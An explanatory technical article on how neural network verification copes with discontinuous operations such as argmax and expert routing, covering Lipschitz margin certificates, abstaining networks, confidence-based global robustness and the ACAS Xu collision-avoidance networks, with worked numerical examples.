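# Discontinuous operations in neural networks and how verification copes with them

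## Continuity, branching and why decisions must jump

A neural network is a function assembled from layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each entry and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. Neural network verification is the attempt to prove statements that hold for every input in some region, such as that no change smaller than a given size can make a classifier miss a stop sign in a photograph. Testing cannot prove such a statement, because even a tiny region contains more inputs than anyone could run, so the proof has to rest on some fact about what the network does between the tested inputs.

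The simplest such fact is a limit on how fast the output can change. A function f has the Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input:

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v.

The bars stand for length, usually Euclidean. A verifier (a program that attempts such proofs) can then run the network once, at x, and conclude that every input within distance r of x has an output within L·r of f(x). With L = 3 and r = 0.1, every such output is within 0.3 of f(x).

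The constant for a deep network comes from the constants of its layers. If f has the constant L₁ and g has the constant L₂, then

‖g(f(u)) − g(f(v))‖ ≤ L₂ · ‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L₂ · L₁ · ‖u − v‖,

so constants multiply when one function feeds another. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the field, list the values for the usual parts. For a weight matrix the constant is its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix stretches any vector. ReLU, the function max(0, x) that many networks apply after each matrix, has the constant 1. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, has 1/2, and the S-shaped sigmoid function has 1/4. Earlier papers had given 1 for both softmax and sigmoid. That mistake never made a proof wrong, since a larger constant is still a valid bound, but it cost a factor of two or four wherever the function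 occurred.

Products of constants can be very loose. If one matrix stretches the first coordinate by 10 and shrinks the second to a tenth, and the next matrix does the reverse, each has the constant 10 and the product rule gives 100. Yet together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Zhou, Shaikh and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* that multiplying layer constants works for large networks but gives loose bounds, while computing the exact constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so the work can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. Some layers, such as self-attention, have no global constant. Self-attention is the part of a language model that combines information from different positions in a text, and its possible rate of change grows with the size of the input. However, Luo and colleagues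 report finite bounds within any given ball, which is enough for a proof about nearby inputs.

### Programs that branch

An if-statement can make a program discontinuous. In *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, Goubault and Putot (2013) study a toy program whose input x lies between 1 and 3. If x ≤ 2, the program sets y = x + 2; otherwise it sets y = x. At x = 2 the output is 4, and at x = 2.001 it is 2.001. The inputs differ by 0.001 and the outputs by 1.999, a ratio of 1,999. This ratio grows without limit as the second input approaches 2, so the program has no Lipschitz constant L.

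Goubault and Putot were concerned with rounding. Suppose the stored value of x is too high by a small error u. When the true value is 2, exact arithmetic takes the first branch and gives 4, while the machine compares 2 + u with 2, takes the second branch and gives 2 + u. The result is wrong by almost 2, however small u is. A test that can come out differently in finite precision than in exact arithmetic is called an unstable test. Here it affects true values above 2 − u and up to 2. According to Goubault and Putot, the error analyses of the time all assumed that both executions take the same branch. For this program such an analysis would report an error of about u, so it would be unsound, meaning that it can certify a false claim. They fix this by finding the inputs for which the two executions can take different branches, bounding the difference between the branches over those inputs only,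 and adding that difference, here −2, to the error as a separate term.

The same toy program also computes z = x·x in both branches, so z does not jump. A branch is therefore a reason to check for a jump, but it does not prove that there is one. Darulova and Kuncak (2013), in *On Sound Compilation of Reals*, give a less trivial example, a function that computes the area of a triangle with one of two formulas, depending on which of two sides is shorter. Errors of up to 7.22 × 10⁻¹⁶ in the comparison can select the wrong formula, but their tool proved that the error in the area still stays within the required 10⁻¹¹. A real jump can also be tolerable. In a two-piece approximation of a jet engine controller, Darulova and Kuncak (2014), in *Towards a Compiler for Reals*, bounded the gap between the pieces by 0.0428, or by 0.0450 after allowing for rounding and for input errors of 0.001. The engine's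 designer would have to decide whether a difference of up to 0.0450 is acceptable.

### Jumps and kinks

At a jump, arbitrarily close inputs can give outputs at least a fixed distance apart. ReLU has only a kink at zero, where its slope changes from 0 to 1 but the function stays continuous. Jumps and kinks are easy to confuse because verifiers split cases for both. A ReLU neuron outputs 0 for negative inputs and returns positive inputs unchanged, so an exact analysis considers both cases for each neuron whose input sign is uncertain, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations.

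Taking the wrong branch matters less when a function is continuous. If a rounding error of size u flips the sign of a ReLU's input, the output changes by at most u, because the two pieces meet at zero. A verifier can therefore treat ReLU as a function with Lipschitz constant 1 when splitting into cases would take too much computation, though the resulting bound is looser. This doesn't work for a function with a jump, because it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

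### Why every decision has a boundary

A classifier that uses more than one label must jump somewhere, however it is designed. Zhou and colleagues prove this for inputs from a box, such as all images whose pixel values lie between two limits. Labels form a discrete set, so we can define the distance between any two different labels as 1. If the classifier were continuous, a small enough change of input would move the label by less than 1, and therefore not at all. Every input labelled "stop sign" would then be surrounded by a small ball of inputs with the same label, so the "stop sign" inputs would form an open set, as would the inputs with any other label. A continuous classifier that used two or more labels would therefore split the box into at least two non-empty open sets that do not overlap. But a box is connected, which means that no such split exists, so a continuous classifier must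 give every input the same label.

Bisection gives a more concrete argument by locating the jump. If two inputs have different labels, the point halfway between them has a different label from at least one of them. The segment between the midpoint and that input therefore also has ends with different labels, and we can halve it in the same way. After twenty rounds, the two ends are about a millionth of the original distance apart and still have different labels. In exact arithmetic, the segments shrink to a single point, and there are inputs arbitrarily close to that point with a different label from it.

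We can choose how to describe the boundary. According to *Instability of computer vision models is a necessary result of the task* (2023), insisting on continuity leaves some inputs with several labels or none. Zhou and colleagues allow several labels. Their example returns c₁ for x ≤ 0 and c₂ for x > 0, and its tightest robust version returns both labels at x = 0 and one label everywhere else. Similarly, *Persistent Classification* (2024) treats the result of argmax, the operation that picks the highest score, as a set of highest-scoring classes, which has more than one member exactly on the decision boundary.

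The theorem guarantees that a boundary exists and that some possible inputs lie arbitrarily close to it, but not that any real photograph lies near it. Zhou and colleagues note that the boundary itself has zero volume in typical applications. How often real inputs come close to it is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems.

A similar limit applies to physical devices. In *Buridan's Principle*, Lamport (1984) argued that no device can turn a continuous range of inputs into a discrete decision within a time fixed in advance. The name comes from the ass that starves midway between two bales of hay. If the bales are at positions 0 and 1, an ass that starts at either bale stays there. If its position after t seconds depends continuously on its starting position x, then as x runs from 0 to 1, the later position also runs from 0 to 1 and passes through everything between.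 Some starting points therefore leave the ass short of both bales. This holds for any t, including one long enough for the ass to starve. In Lamport's view, random noise doesn't remove the problem. Vibrations make it impossible to balance a ball on a knife edge on purpose, but if the ball is placed at random, they are as likely to keep it from falling as to make it fall. Similarly, noise prevents anyone from starving the ass deliberately, but the ass can still starve by accident.

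Engineers encountered the principle in the arbiter, a circuit that has to decide, for instance, whether an outside device has already raised a signal. While undecided, the arbiter can put 2.5 volts on a wire where 0 volts means zero and 5 volts means one, which some circuits read as zero and others as one. With good design, the chance that the arbiter is still undecided falls exponentially with time, so a short wait makes it negligible.

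The argument depends on assuming continuity. Lamport defends this assumption as something physicists generally require of a theory, but concedes that no experiment of finite precision could confirm it. His practical conclusion is only that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. A computer that compares two stored numbers does finish on time, because the input to the comparison is no longer continuous. Its memory holds voltages from two separate ranges. The hard step came earlier, when a sensor turned a physical quantity into bits. The output still jumps between two neighbouring stored values that have different labels.

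### Operations that jump, and three questions to ask of them

Deployed networks contain several operations whose output can jump. Argmax returns the position of the largest number in a list, and a classifier applies it to its logits, the raw scores for the classes. Top-k selection keeps the k largest entries and drops the rest, as a search engine does when it shows the ten best matches. Expert routing uses top-k selection inside the network. A mixture-of-experts model contains several interchangeable sub-networks, called experts, and a small router scores them for each token (a word or piece of a word) and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

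Quantization rounds numbers to a grid so that a network needs less memory and runs faster. Floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers approximate real numbers, also rounds after each operation, but on a much finer grid. Language models usually produce text by sampling tokens. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a logit, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. The probabilities vary continuously with the logits, but for any fixed outcome of the random number generator, the choice jumps from one token to another.

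The trouble such an operation causes depends on how far the input is from a tie, how large the jump is there, and how many branches there are. A tie is an input at which two competing scores are equal or, for rounding, a value halfway between two grid points. Rounding to a grid with a spacing of 0.1 jumps by 0.1. A switch from "stop sign" to "speed limit" has no natural size, and its effect depends on what the car does with the label. A switch of experts changes the layer's output by the difference between the experts' weighted outputs. A ten-class argmax has 10 branches. A choice of 2 experts out of 8 has 28, and a network that makes this choice in each of 32 layers has more than 10⁴⁶ possible routes for a single token.

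### One example, three remedies

The step classifier of Zhou and colleagues can be extended to the whole number line, with scores of −x for c₁ and x for c₂ and ties going to c₁. A second program outputs y = x + 1 if the label is c₁ and y = x if it is c₂. At x = 0 the label changes and y drops from 1 to 0.

The remedy that needs the least computation is to check the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. At x = 0.3 the scores are 0.3 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.6. Each score has Lipschitz constant 1, so changing the input by r can close the gap by at most 2r. The label therefore remains c₂ as long as 2r is less than 0.6, or r is less than 0.3. This is a certificate, a proof that the result stays the same throughout a stated region, and 0.3 is its certified radius. The radius is exact here, but an overestimated Lipschitz constant would make it smaller than the true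 distance to the boundary. At x = 0.01 the same calculation gives a radius of only 0.01, and at the tie the radius is zero.

Suppose instead that the question is whether y stays between 0 and 1 for all x from −0.1 to 0.5. The label changes inside that region, so no margin can cover it. A case split can, because it divides the inputs by the branch they take and verifies each branch separately. For x from −0.1 to 0, the output is x + 1, which lies between 0.9 and 1. For x above 0 and up to 0.5, the output is x, which lies between 0 and 0.5. The property therefore holds despite the jump. This method needs one proof per branch, which is easy with two branches but infeasible with 10⁴⁶ unless most of them can be ruled out beforehand.

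Averaging changes the function itself. If a random number, uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, is added to x before classifying, the probability of c₂ is x + 0.5 for x between −0.5 and 0.5. Below that range it is 0, and above it 1. This turns the step into a ramp with Lipschitz constant 1. At x = 0.3 the probability is 0.8, which is 0.3 above one half, so c₂ remains the majority class for every input less than 0.3 away. The averaged scores are now continuous, but the majority vote still jumps at x = 0.

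The certificate also applies only to the averaged system, which can be much less useful than the original. Averaging the output y over the same noise gives 0.5 for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, so the result is smooth but doesn't depend on the input in that range. Narrower noise keeps more of the original behaviour but makes the ramp steeper. With noise between −0.1 and 0.1, the Lipschitz constant of the averaged probability rises from 1 to 5.

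## Argmax: certifying a class decision by its margin

In a classifier, only the final argmax is discontinuous, and only where two logits tie for first place. A verifier can therefore certify a class decision by using F, the continuous function that computes the logits from the input x, to bound how far x must move before a tie can occur.

### From logits to a certified radius

Suppose that F has the Lipschitz constant L in the Euclidean norm, that class y has the highest logit at x, and that its margin over the runner-up is m. Now move the input by δ. Let a be the resulting change in the logit of y, and b the change in the logit of some rival class. The rival can catch up only if b − a is at least m. The constant L limits a and b jointly, because they are two entries of a vector whose length is at most L·‖δ‖:

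a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖².

Since (b − a)² + (a + b)² = 2(a² + b²), it follows that

b − a ≤ √2 · √(a² + b²) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖.

The gap closes by at most √2·L per unit of distance, so the class cannot change as long as

‖δ‖ < m / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the shortest way to a tie is to lower the winning logit by m/2 and raise the rival by m/2. This step has length √(m²/4 + m²/4) = m/√2 in logit space, so the input must move at least m/(√2L). The factor differs in other norms. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) give the general formula in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*. For the maximum norm (the largest change in any single entry), it yields a radius of m/(2L), because each of the two logits can move by the full L·‖δ‖ and the gap between them can therefore shrink by 2L·‖δ‖.

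m/(√2·L) is the largest radius that can be guaranteed from m and L alone. Some maps reach a tie at exactly this distance. In one such map, the logits for y and the runner-up move in opposite directions, each at the rate L/√2, as the input moves along one fixed line, while the other logits stay constant. A unit step along the line moves the logit vector by √(L²/2 + L²/2) = L, so the map has Lipschitz constant L. The gap between the two logits closes at the rate √2·L, so they tie at distance m/(√2·L), and any larger radius would be incorrect for this map.

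For a particular network, the true distance to the decision boundary may be much larger than the certified radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known Lipschitz constant, explains when the two are equal. With two classes and a score difference whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the certified radius underestimates the distance wherever the difference grows more slowly than the constant allows. Signed distance classifiers keep the slope at exactly 1 near the boundary, so their certified radius equals the size of the smallest change that flips the class.

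### Why the margin alone proves nothing

A margin measures robustness only when divided by a rate of change. Multiplying every logit by 10 changes no decision and makes the margin ten times as large, but the Lipschitz constant L also grows tenfold, so the certified radius stays the same.

Brau and colleagues show how misleading the margin can be, using an image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. ResNet-56, a conventionally trained network, classifies the image with a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 is enough to reduce that margin to zero. A network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34 by the formula above. ResNet-56's decision is much more fragile even though its margin is about thirty times as large.

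The L in the formula must also be a true upper bound. The power method, a common way to compute the largest singular value of a weight matrix, approaches that value from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. As Brau and colleagues point out, the certified radius is then too large and the certificate is unsound. Rounding errors can have the same effect.

A sound certificate guarantees only that the decision is stable. If the network mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that it makes the same mistake on every nearby input. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certified radius of at least a chosen ε.

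### A separate constant for each rival

A single Lipschitz constant L for all the logits gives every pair of classes the same worst-case bound. A verifier can instead bound the difference between the winning logit and each rival. If F_y − F_j has the Lipschitz constant L_yj, then no perturbation smaller than (F_y(x) − F_j(x)) / L_yj can raise F_j above F_y, and the certified radius is the smallest of these quotients over all rivals. The derivation above shows that the best L_yj is at most √2·L, so the best pairwise constants never give a smaller radius than the single constant.

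If a network gives three classes the logits 4.0, 2.6 and 1.0, the margin is 1.4. With a Lipschitz constant of L = 2, the certified radius is 1.4 / (√2 · 2), or about 0.49. Now suppose the difference between the first and second logits has a Lipschitz constant of 1.75, and the difference between the first and third has one of 2.5. The input must then change by at least 1.4 / 1.75 = 0.8 before the second logit can equal the first, and by at least 3.0 / 2.5 = 1.2 before the third can. The certified radius is the smaller of these, 0.8, which is over 60% larger than before for the same network and input.

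A class ranked below the runner-up can need a smaller change to overtake the top class. If the first of these constants were 1.0, the second class would need a change of 1.4, but the third class, despite its much lower logit, would need only 1.2 and so would set the limit.

Pairwise constants are easy to obtain when the last layer is linear. Each logit is then a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers, so the difference between two logits is a weighted sum of the same features, with weights w_y − w_j, where w_y and w_j are the weight vectors of the two classes. If the earlier layers have the constant K, the composition rule gives L_yj ≤ K · ‖w_y − w_j‖. Similar classes, such as two breeds of dog, may share most of their weights, in which case the difference between their logits changes slowly. Luo and colleagues also prove that adding the constants of two functions gives a valid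 constant for their sum or difference. This sum rule needs less information, but it ignores anything the two logits have in common.

### Networks with a small constant by design

For an ordinary network, multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants usually gives a very large L and a negligible radius. The alternative is to build the network with a small L, typically by giving every layer a Lipschitz constant of 1. One forward pass then provides both the class and its certificate.

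Brau and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing this, most of them based on orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. The earliest adds a penalty to the training objective that pulls each weight matrix towards an orthogonal one. The matrices end up only nearly orthogonal, so there is no strict bound. Most later designs compute the weights from unconstrained parameters, using a formula whose result always has the constant 1. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ, so training can change θ freely. The third approach changes the optimizer instead, so that each training step moves from one orthogonal matrix to another. LipNeXt, a 2026 design for models with billions of parameters, uses this approach.

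A small Lipschitz constant doesn't guarantee a large certified radius, because the network's margins can also be tiny. Training therefore penalizes any example whose margin is below √2·L·ε, the value that certifies the radius ε. One widely used training loss has a temperature setting that raises certified accuracy at large radii but causes more mistakes on unmodified inputs.

The choice of layers can also limit the certified radius. Zhang and colleagues study inputs made of d zeros and ones, labelled by simple rules such as logical AND. Any two distinct inputs are at distance 1 in the maximum norm, and a nearest-neighbour classifier with Lipschitz constant 1 certifies a radius of 1/2 on all of them. A standard network alternates weight matrices with a function applied to each entry separately. If its layers all have Lipschitz constant 1, there are datasets of this kind on which it cannot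 certify a radius above 1/(2d), however large the network is. For d = 100, this limit is 0.005. Networks that also sort values or take the maximum over several neurons can avoid it.

Brau and colleagues do not rank current designs by performance because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and the radius required. They report that adding images made by generative models raised certified accuracy by up to 8% in some experiments. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set adds about 5%, so a gain of 20% would take sixteen times as much data. The highest accuracy under attack that they cite for CIFAR-10 is 74%, achieved by a model trained on 300 million generated images, but this result is not certified. They know of no transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional image networks.

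### Argmax as a list of linear inequalities

A complete verifier, given enough time, either proves a property or finds a counterexample. It needs no Lipschitz constant, and it can deal with argmax by a case split over the rivals. "Class y wins" means the same as

F_y(x) − F_j(x) > 0 for every class j other than y,

which is one linear inequality in the logits per rival. To prove that y wins throughout a region, the verifier searches the region once for each rival, looking for an input at which F_j(x) ≥ F_y(x). If every search ends with a proof that no such input exists, the class is certain. In the example with three classes there are two searches, one for an input whose second logit reaches the first, and one for an input whose third logit does.

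None of these searches contains argmax, so none has to handle its discontinuity. In a ReLU network, each logit is a linear function of the input once we fix which neurons receive positive inputs. If the input region is a box, each such case is a system of linear inequalities, which linear programming can solve. Ten classes require only nine searches. The difficulty is the number of ReLU cases, which makes the whole problem NP-complete. When the verifier can finish, repeating the proof for larger and smaller regions locates the distance to the decision boundary as closely as desired, while the margin certificate gives only a lower bound.

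### Abstaining near the boundary

Both methods certify one input at a time. A stronger guarantee would be that any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same class. But the bisection argument shows that no classifier can meet this guarantee for any ε above zero if it uses at least two classes on a connected input space. Better training can't help, so researchers have weakened the property instead.

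GloRo networks, which Leino, Wang and Fredrikson introduced in 2021, can abstain instead of returning a class. Brau and colleagues describe the design as adding an output called "abstain", whose score is the runner-up's logit plus √2·L·ε. The network abstains when this score is the highest, which happens exactly when the margin is too small to certify the radius ε. For example, if the logits are 4.0, 2.6 and 1.0 and L = 2, the abstain score at ε = 0.3 is about 3.45, so the network returns the first class. At ε = 0.5 the score is about 4.01, so the network abstains.

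Every class that such a network returns has a certified radius of ε. Two inputs with different returned classes are more than 2ε apart, because the difference between the two classes' logits must go from above √2·L·ε to below −√2·L·ε, and it changes by at most √2·L per unit of distance. The network abstains in the region between the two classes. The output still jumps between a class and "abstain" at the edges of this region, but these jumps don't violate the guarantee, because abstention is defined as compatible with any class.

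A network that always abstains would satisfy the guarantee. Training discourages this by treating "abstain" as another wrong answer, which penalizes the network for every training example near a boundary. A later method, EMMA, adjusts the required lead over each rival class, requiring the largest lead over the closest one.

### Robustness for confident inputs only

The other way to weaken the property is to require robustness only where the network is confident. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) defines confidence as the highest softmax probability. Its property holds for a threshold κ if every input with confidence above κ has the same class as all inputs within ε of it. On a decision boundary, two classes tie for the highest probability, so neither can have more than 0.5, and a threshold above 0.5 excludes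 the boundary. The property still constrains the network, because confidence must stay at or below κ everywhere within ε of a boundary.

This property is closely related to the margin certificate. If the winning class has probability above κ, each rival has less than 1 − κ, so the winner leads every rival by more than ln(κ/(1 − κ)) in the logits. For κ = 0.9, the lead is at least 2.19. If L = 2, the property holds in the Euclidean norm for every ε up to 2.19 / (√2 · 2), or about 0.77. But most networks have no useful L, so a verifier has to prove the property directly.

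The proof concerns pairs of inputs, so Athavale and colleagues give the verifier two copies of the network. They run a separate query for each label the first copy might return, and replace softmax with a piecewise-linear approximation. The approximation is almost exact with two classes, but with three the confidence can be off by about 0.17, and the error grows with the number of classes. This restricted the method to networks with two to five outputs.

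They tested it on four small networks trained on public datasets about credit risk, income, bar exams and criminal reoffending. The credit network had counterexamples at thresholds below 0.7, but above 0.75 they proved it robust even for large input changes. The other three were robust at every threshold above 0.5, with proofs taking 50 seconds or less. Robustness alone does not rule out that a network gives every input the same class, since such a network would also be robust.

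Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) relax the property further in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*. In their example, a network recognizes a dog with 95% confidence, but after a few pixels change, it calls the dog a cat with 60% confidence. The 2024 definition counts this as a failure. But if the system refers every answer below 80% confidence to a person, nobody would act on the second answer. Their symmetric definition therefore counts a pair of inputs as a failure only if the network's confidence is above the threshold on both.

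A network with one input x and the logits x and 0 shows the difference. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when |x| is above ln 3, about 1.099. Let ε be 1.5. The inputs 1.1 and −0.4 are 1.5 apart and have different classes, and the network is confident on the first, so the original definition fails. Confident inputs of different classes are always at least 2.19 apart, so the symmetric definition holds. The symmetric definition describes a system that abstains below a fixed confidence, much like a GloRo network. A GloRo network's cut-off follows from L and needs no further proof, but here the user picks the threshold and the verifier has to show that it is high enough.

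Their tool, TwoSafe, bounds the outputs for both inputs and also, separately, the difference between them. Suppose that an input can range from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.1. The tool writes the pair as

x = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b and y = 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c,

where a, b and c each range from −1 to 1. Both values can then reach any point between 0 and 1, but their difference, 0.05(b − c), never exceeds 0.1. TwoSafe carries these expressions through the network layer by layer, with an extra error term for each ReLU whose sign is uncertain. At the output it uses the linear inequalities for argmax again, with the confidence threshold as an offset. For each pair of different classes j and k, it checks whether j could lead every rival by ln(κ/(1 − κ)) for the first input while k does so for the second. If this is impossible for all pairs, the property holds.

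If the bounds are too loose to decide, the tool splits the range of a, b or c and tries again. It cannot cut the input range in half and check each half separately, because the proof would not cover pairs with one member in each half.

The table gives the lowest threshold that TwoSafe proved within a two-hour limit, and the running time. Here ε is the largest change allowed in each input value.

| Network | Inputs / ReLUs / classes | ε | Original definition | Symmetric definition |
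|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (bar exam results) | 4 / 7 / 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 (1.5 s) | 0.6 (2 s) |
| LHC (particle types at CERN) | 16 / 80 / 5 | 0.001 | 0.9 (0.7 s) | 0.8 (58 s) |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 / 300 / 5 | 0.001 | 0.7 (6,742 s) | 0.6 (6,914 s) |
| HAR (human activity from sensors) | 561 / 500 / 6 | 0.001 | 0.6 (1.4 s) | 0.6 (11 s) |
| HAR | 561 / 500 / 6 | 0.01 | 0.99 (2.5 s) | 0.9 (11 s) |

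The lowest threshold Athavale and colleagues tried was 0.6. Apart from the tiny Law network, the 2024 method solved none of these cases, because it ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. The progress is considerable, but the guarantees are still narrow. HAR's inputs run from −1 to 1, so an ε of 0.001 is one two-thousandth of the range. With ε at 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a real counterexample to the symmetric property.

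### When no input is confident enough

Raising the threshold makes the property easier to prove, because fewer inputs have to satisfy it. If no input reaches the threshold, the property holds vacuously. Athavale and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this risk for networks with low confidence. They argue that an accurate network with low confidence is badly calibrated, meaning its stated confidence does not match how often it is right, and that correcting this is a separate problem.

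Confidence depends on the scale of the logits. The logits 4.0, 2.6 and 1.0 give a confidence of 0.77. Dividing them by 10 lowers the confidence to 0.38 but does not change the predicted class or the true distance to the decision boundary. Dividing all of a network's logits by 10 could therefore turn a failed proof at the threshold 0.75 into a successful one without making any decision more robust.

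Of the two networks that Brau and colleagues compared on the CIFAR-10 image, the less robust one is more confident. ResNet-56's margin of 10.2 gives it a confidence above 0.999, but a change of length 0.07 to the image removes the top class's lead. The network with Lipschitz constant 1 has a margin of about 0.34, so its confidence is below 0.59, but its certified radius is 0.24. A confidence threshold of 0.6 would therefore accept the ResNet-56 decision and reject the more robust one.

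A proven threshold is therefore informative only together with the share of realistic inputs that exceed it. For example, Athavale and colleagues also tested the reoffending network for fairness, by checking whether two people with similar records but different ethnicity could be classified differently. They found such a pair in which the network was 96.9% confident about one person, and they could rule out such pairs only for confidence above 99.9%. The proof covers only defendants whose scores are that high, and they may be few.

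Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, consider robustness everywhere unrealistic for many applications. They instead estimate how often an input drawn from a model of realistic data has a counterexample nearby. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes four times as many. The estimate has a small chance of being wrong, and its accuracy depends on how well the model represents real data. Samples from such a model could also be used to estimate how many realistic inputs exceed a given confidence threshold, or how often a GloRo network would abstain.

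## Argmax in a control loop: the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks

A margin certificate covers a single decision. In a control loop, each decision changes the inputs to the next, so one flipped argmax can alter later decisions. A standard example is a set of neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions.

### Forty-five networks and one decision per second

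ACAS Xu belongs to the ACAS X family of systems. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how these systems choose a manoeuvre. Designers compute a table in advance that gives the cost of every available manoeuvre in a grid of situations. In flight, the system interpolates between grid points and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest cost. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) reports that the ACAS Xu tables take up more than 2 GB, which is too large for older avionics. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks that approximate the tables in about 3 MB.

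Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Six layers of 50 ReLU neurons turn these into five scores, one for each advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", which means no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score, which is the same as applying argmax to the negated scores.

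Two more quantities determine which network to run. One is the previous advisory, which has five possible values. The other is τ, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the system rounds to one of nine values between 0 and 100 seconds. This gives 5 × 9 = 45 networks. If both aircraft fly at the same altitude, τ stays at 0 and the system uses only five networks.

The system makes a new decision every second. Each advisory turns the ownship (the aircraft carrying the system), which changes the inputs, and also determines which network is used for the next decision.

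### Why a margin at one step does not settle the loop

Much of the verification work on these networks concerns single decisions. The benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still does. It has ten properties, four for all 45 networks and six for one network each, for a total of 186 problems. One property requires a turn when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching. A verifier can express such a property as linear inequalities in the scores. But Bak and Tran (2022) point out in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that verifying it does not prove that the aircraft miss each other. That also depends on how the ownship moves and on every later advisory.

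A margin certificate has the same limitation, because the next decision has different inputs and perhaps a different network. The states to cover also spread out over time, so later certificates would need a larger radius. If the heading of an intruder flying at 600 feet per second is uncertain by 0.01 radians, its position becomes uncertain by another 6 feet every second, or 120 feet after 20 seconds.

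For some flights, no certificate can exist, because every decision has a boundary. If one intruder triggers its first turn after 10 seconds and another after 11, then some nearly identical flights between their starting states receive different advisories at the same second. Even a large margin at every step would not guarantee safety, because the aircraft could still collide while following a stable sequence of advisories.

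A switch of advisory causes no immediate jump in position, but its effect grows with time. For example, two copies of the ownship start at the same place, both flying at 700 feet per second. One makes a strong left turn for a second and the other a strong right turn, so their headings then differ by 6 degrees. If both continue straight ahead, they move apart at about 73 feet per second and are more than 700 feet apart after ten seconds. In studies of this system, any distance below 500 feet counts as a collision, so a single switch can determine whether a collision occurs.

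The loop is deterministic, so it follows a single path from one exact starting state. But a verifier has to follow a whole region of states, which may contain ties at every decision. With five advisories, there are up to 5ᵀ sequences of advisories after T decisions, which is 9,765,625 after ten decisions and about 9.5 × 10¹³ after twenty. Each sequence can take the aircraft to different positions, so the verifier must also track the motion between decisions.

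### Forward from the start of an encounter

Clavière and colleagues calculate where the aircraft can go from every possible start of an encounter. They assume that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, with the ownship at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and that the intruder never turns. An encounter starts when the intruder comes within 8,000 feet, with the advisory at "clear of conflict", and ends when the intruder leaves that range. They consider flights of up to 20 seconds.

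They divide the 8,000-foot circle into 629 arcs and the intruder's possible headings into 316 intervals, which gives 198,764 starting cells. For each cell, the verifier keeps a list of pairs, each consisting of a box of physical states and one advisory. For every second of the flight, it does the following with each pair:

1. It encloses all the states that the aircraft can pass through during that second under the current advisory, and checks that none of them is a collision.
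2. It selects the network that belongs to the current advisory and computes lower and upper bounds on the five scores over the whole box.
3. It discards every advisory that cannot have the lowest score. For each of the others it creates a new pair, with a box of the states possible at the end of the second.

For example, suppose the score for "clear of conflict" lies between 1 and 3, the score for a weak left turn lies between 2 and 4, and the other scores are at least 5. Either of the first two could be the lowest, so the verifier analyzes both advisories. The split covers every possible advisory, though it may include impossible ones if the bounds are loose.

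The number of pairs could grow fivefold every second. To prevent this, whenever there are more than five pairs, the verifier merges the two closest boxes that have the same advisory into the smallest box that contains both. Boxes with different advisories must stay separate, so five is the lowest limit that always works. With merging, the computation grows linearly with the length of the flight instead of exponentially. But a merged box also contains states that the aircraft cannot reach, and these may make a safe flight look dangerous. When a proof fails, the verifier splits the starting cell into eight smaller ones and tries again, and it can repeat this once.

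The analysis took about 12 days on 24 processor cores and proved the system safe for 90.3% of the possible starts. The remaining 9.7% are undecided, since a failed proof may mean only that the boxes were too large. The proved share was about 75% for intruders approaching from the front left or front right. Clavière and colleagues suggest that an aircraft could switch to a more robust controller if an encounter starts in an unproved cell.

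### Backward from a collision

Bak and Tran work in the opposite direction, but first change the system to make its decisions easier to analyse. Before each decision, they round the aircraft's relative position, speeds and headings to a grid and run the network on the rounded values. The network's weights and arithmetic stay the same, unlike in a quantized network.

Rounding adds jumps, but they occur at the boundaries of grid cells, which are known in advance. In the original system, the boundaries between advisories depend on the weights of all 300 neurons. In the rounded system, every state in a grid cell gives the network the same inputs, so for a given previous advisory and τ, the whole cell has one advisory, which can be found by running the network once. The verifier can therefore work through a finite list of inputs instead of a continuum, without bounding the scores or splitting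 cases over the ReLUs. This method works for any type of network, as long as the list is short enough to be manageable.

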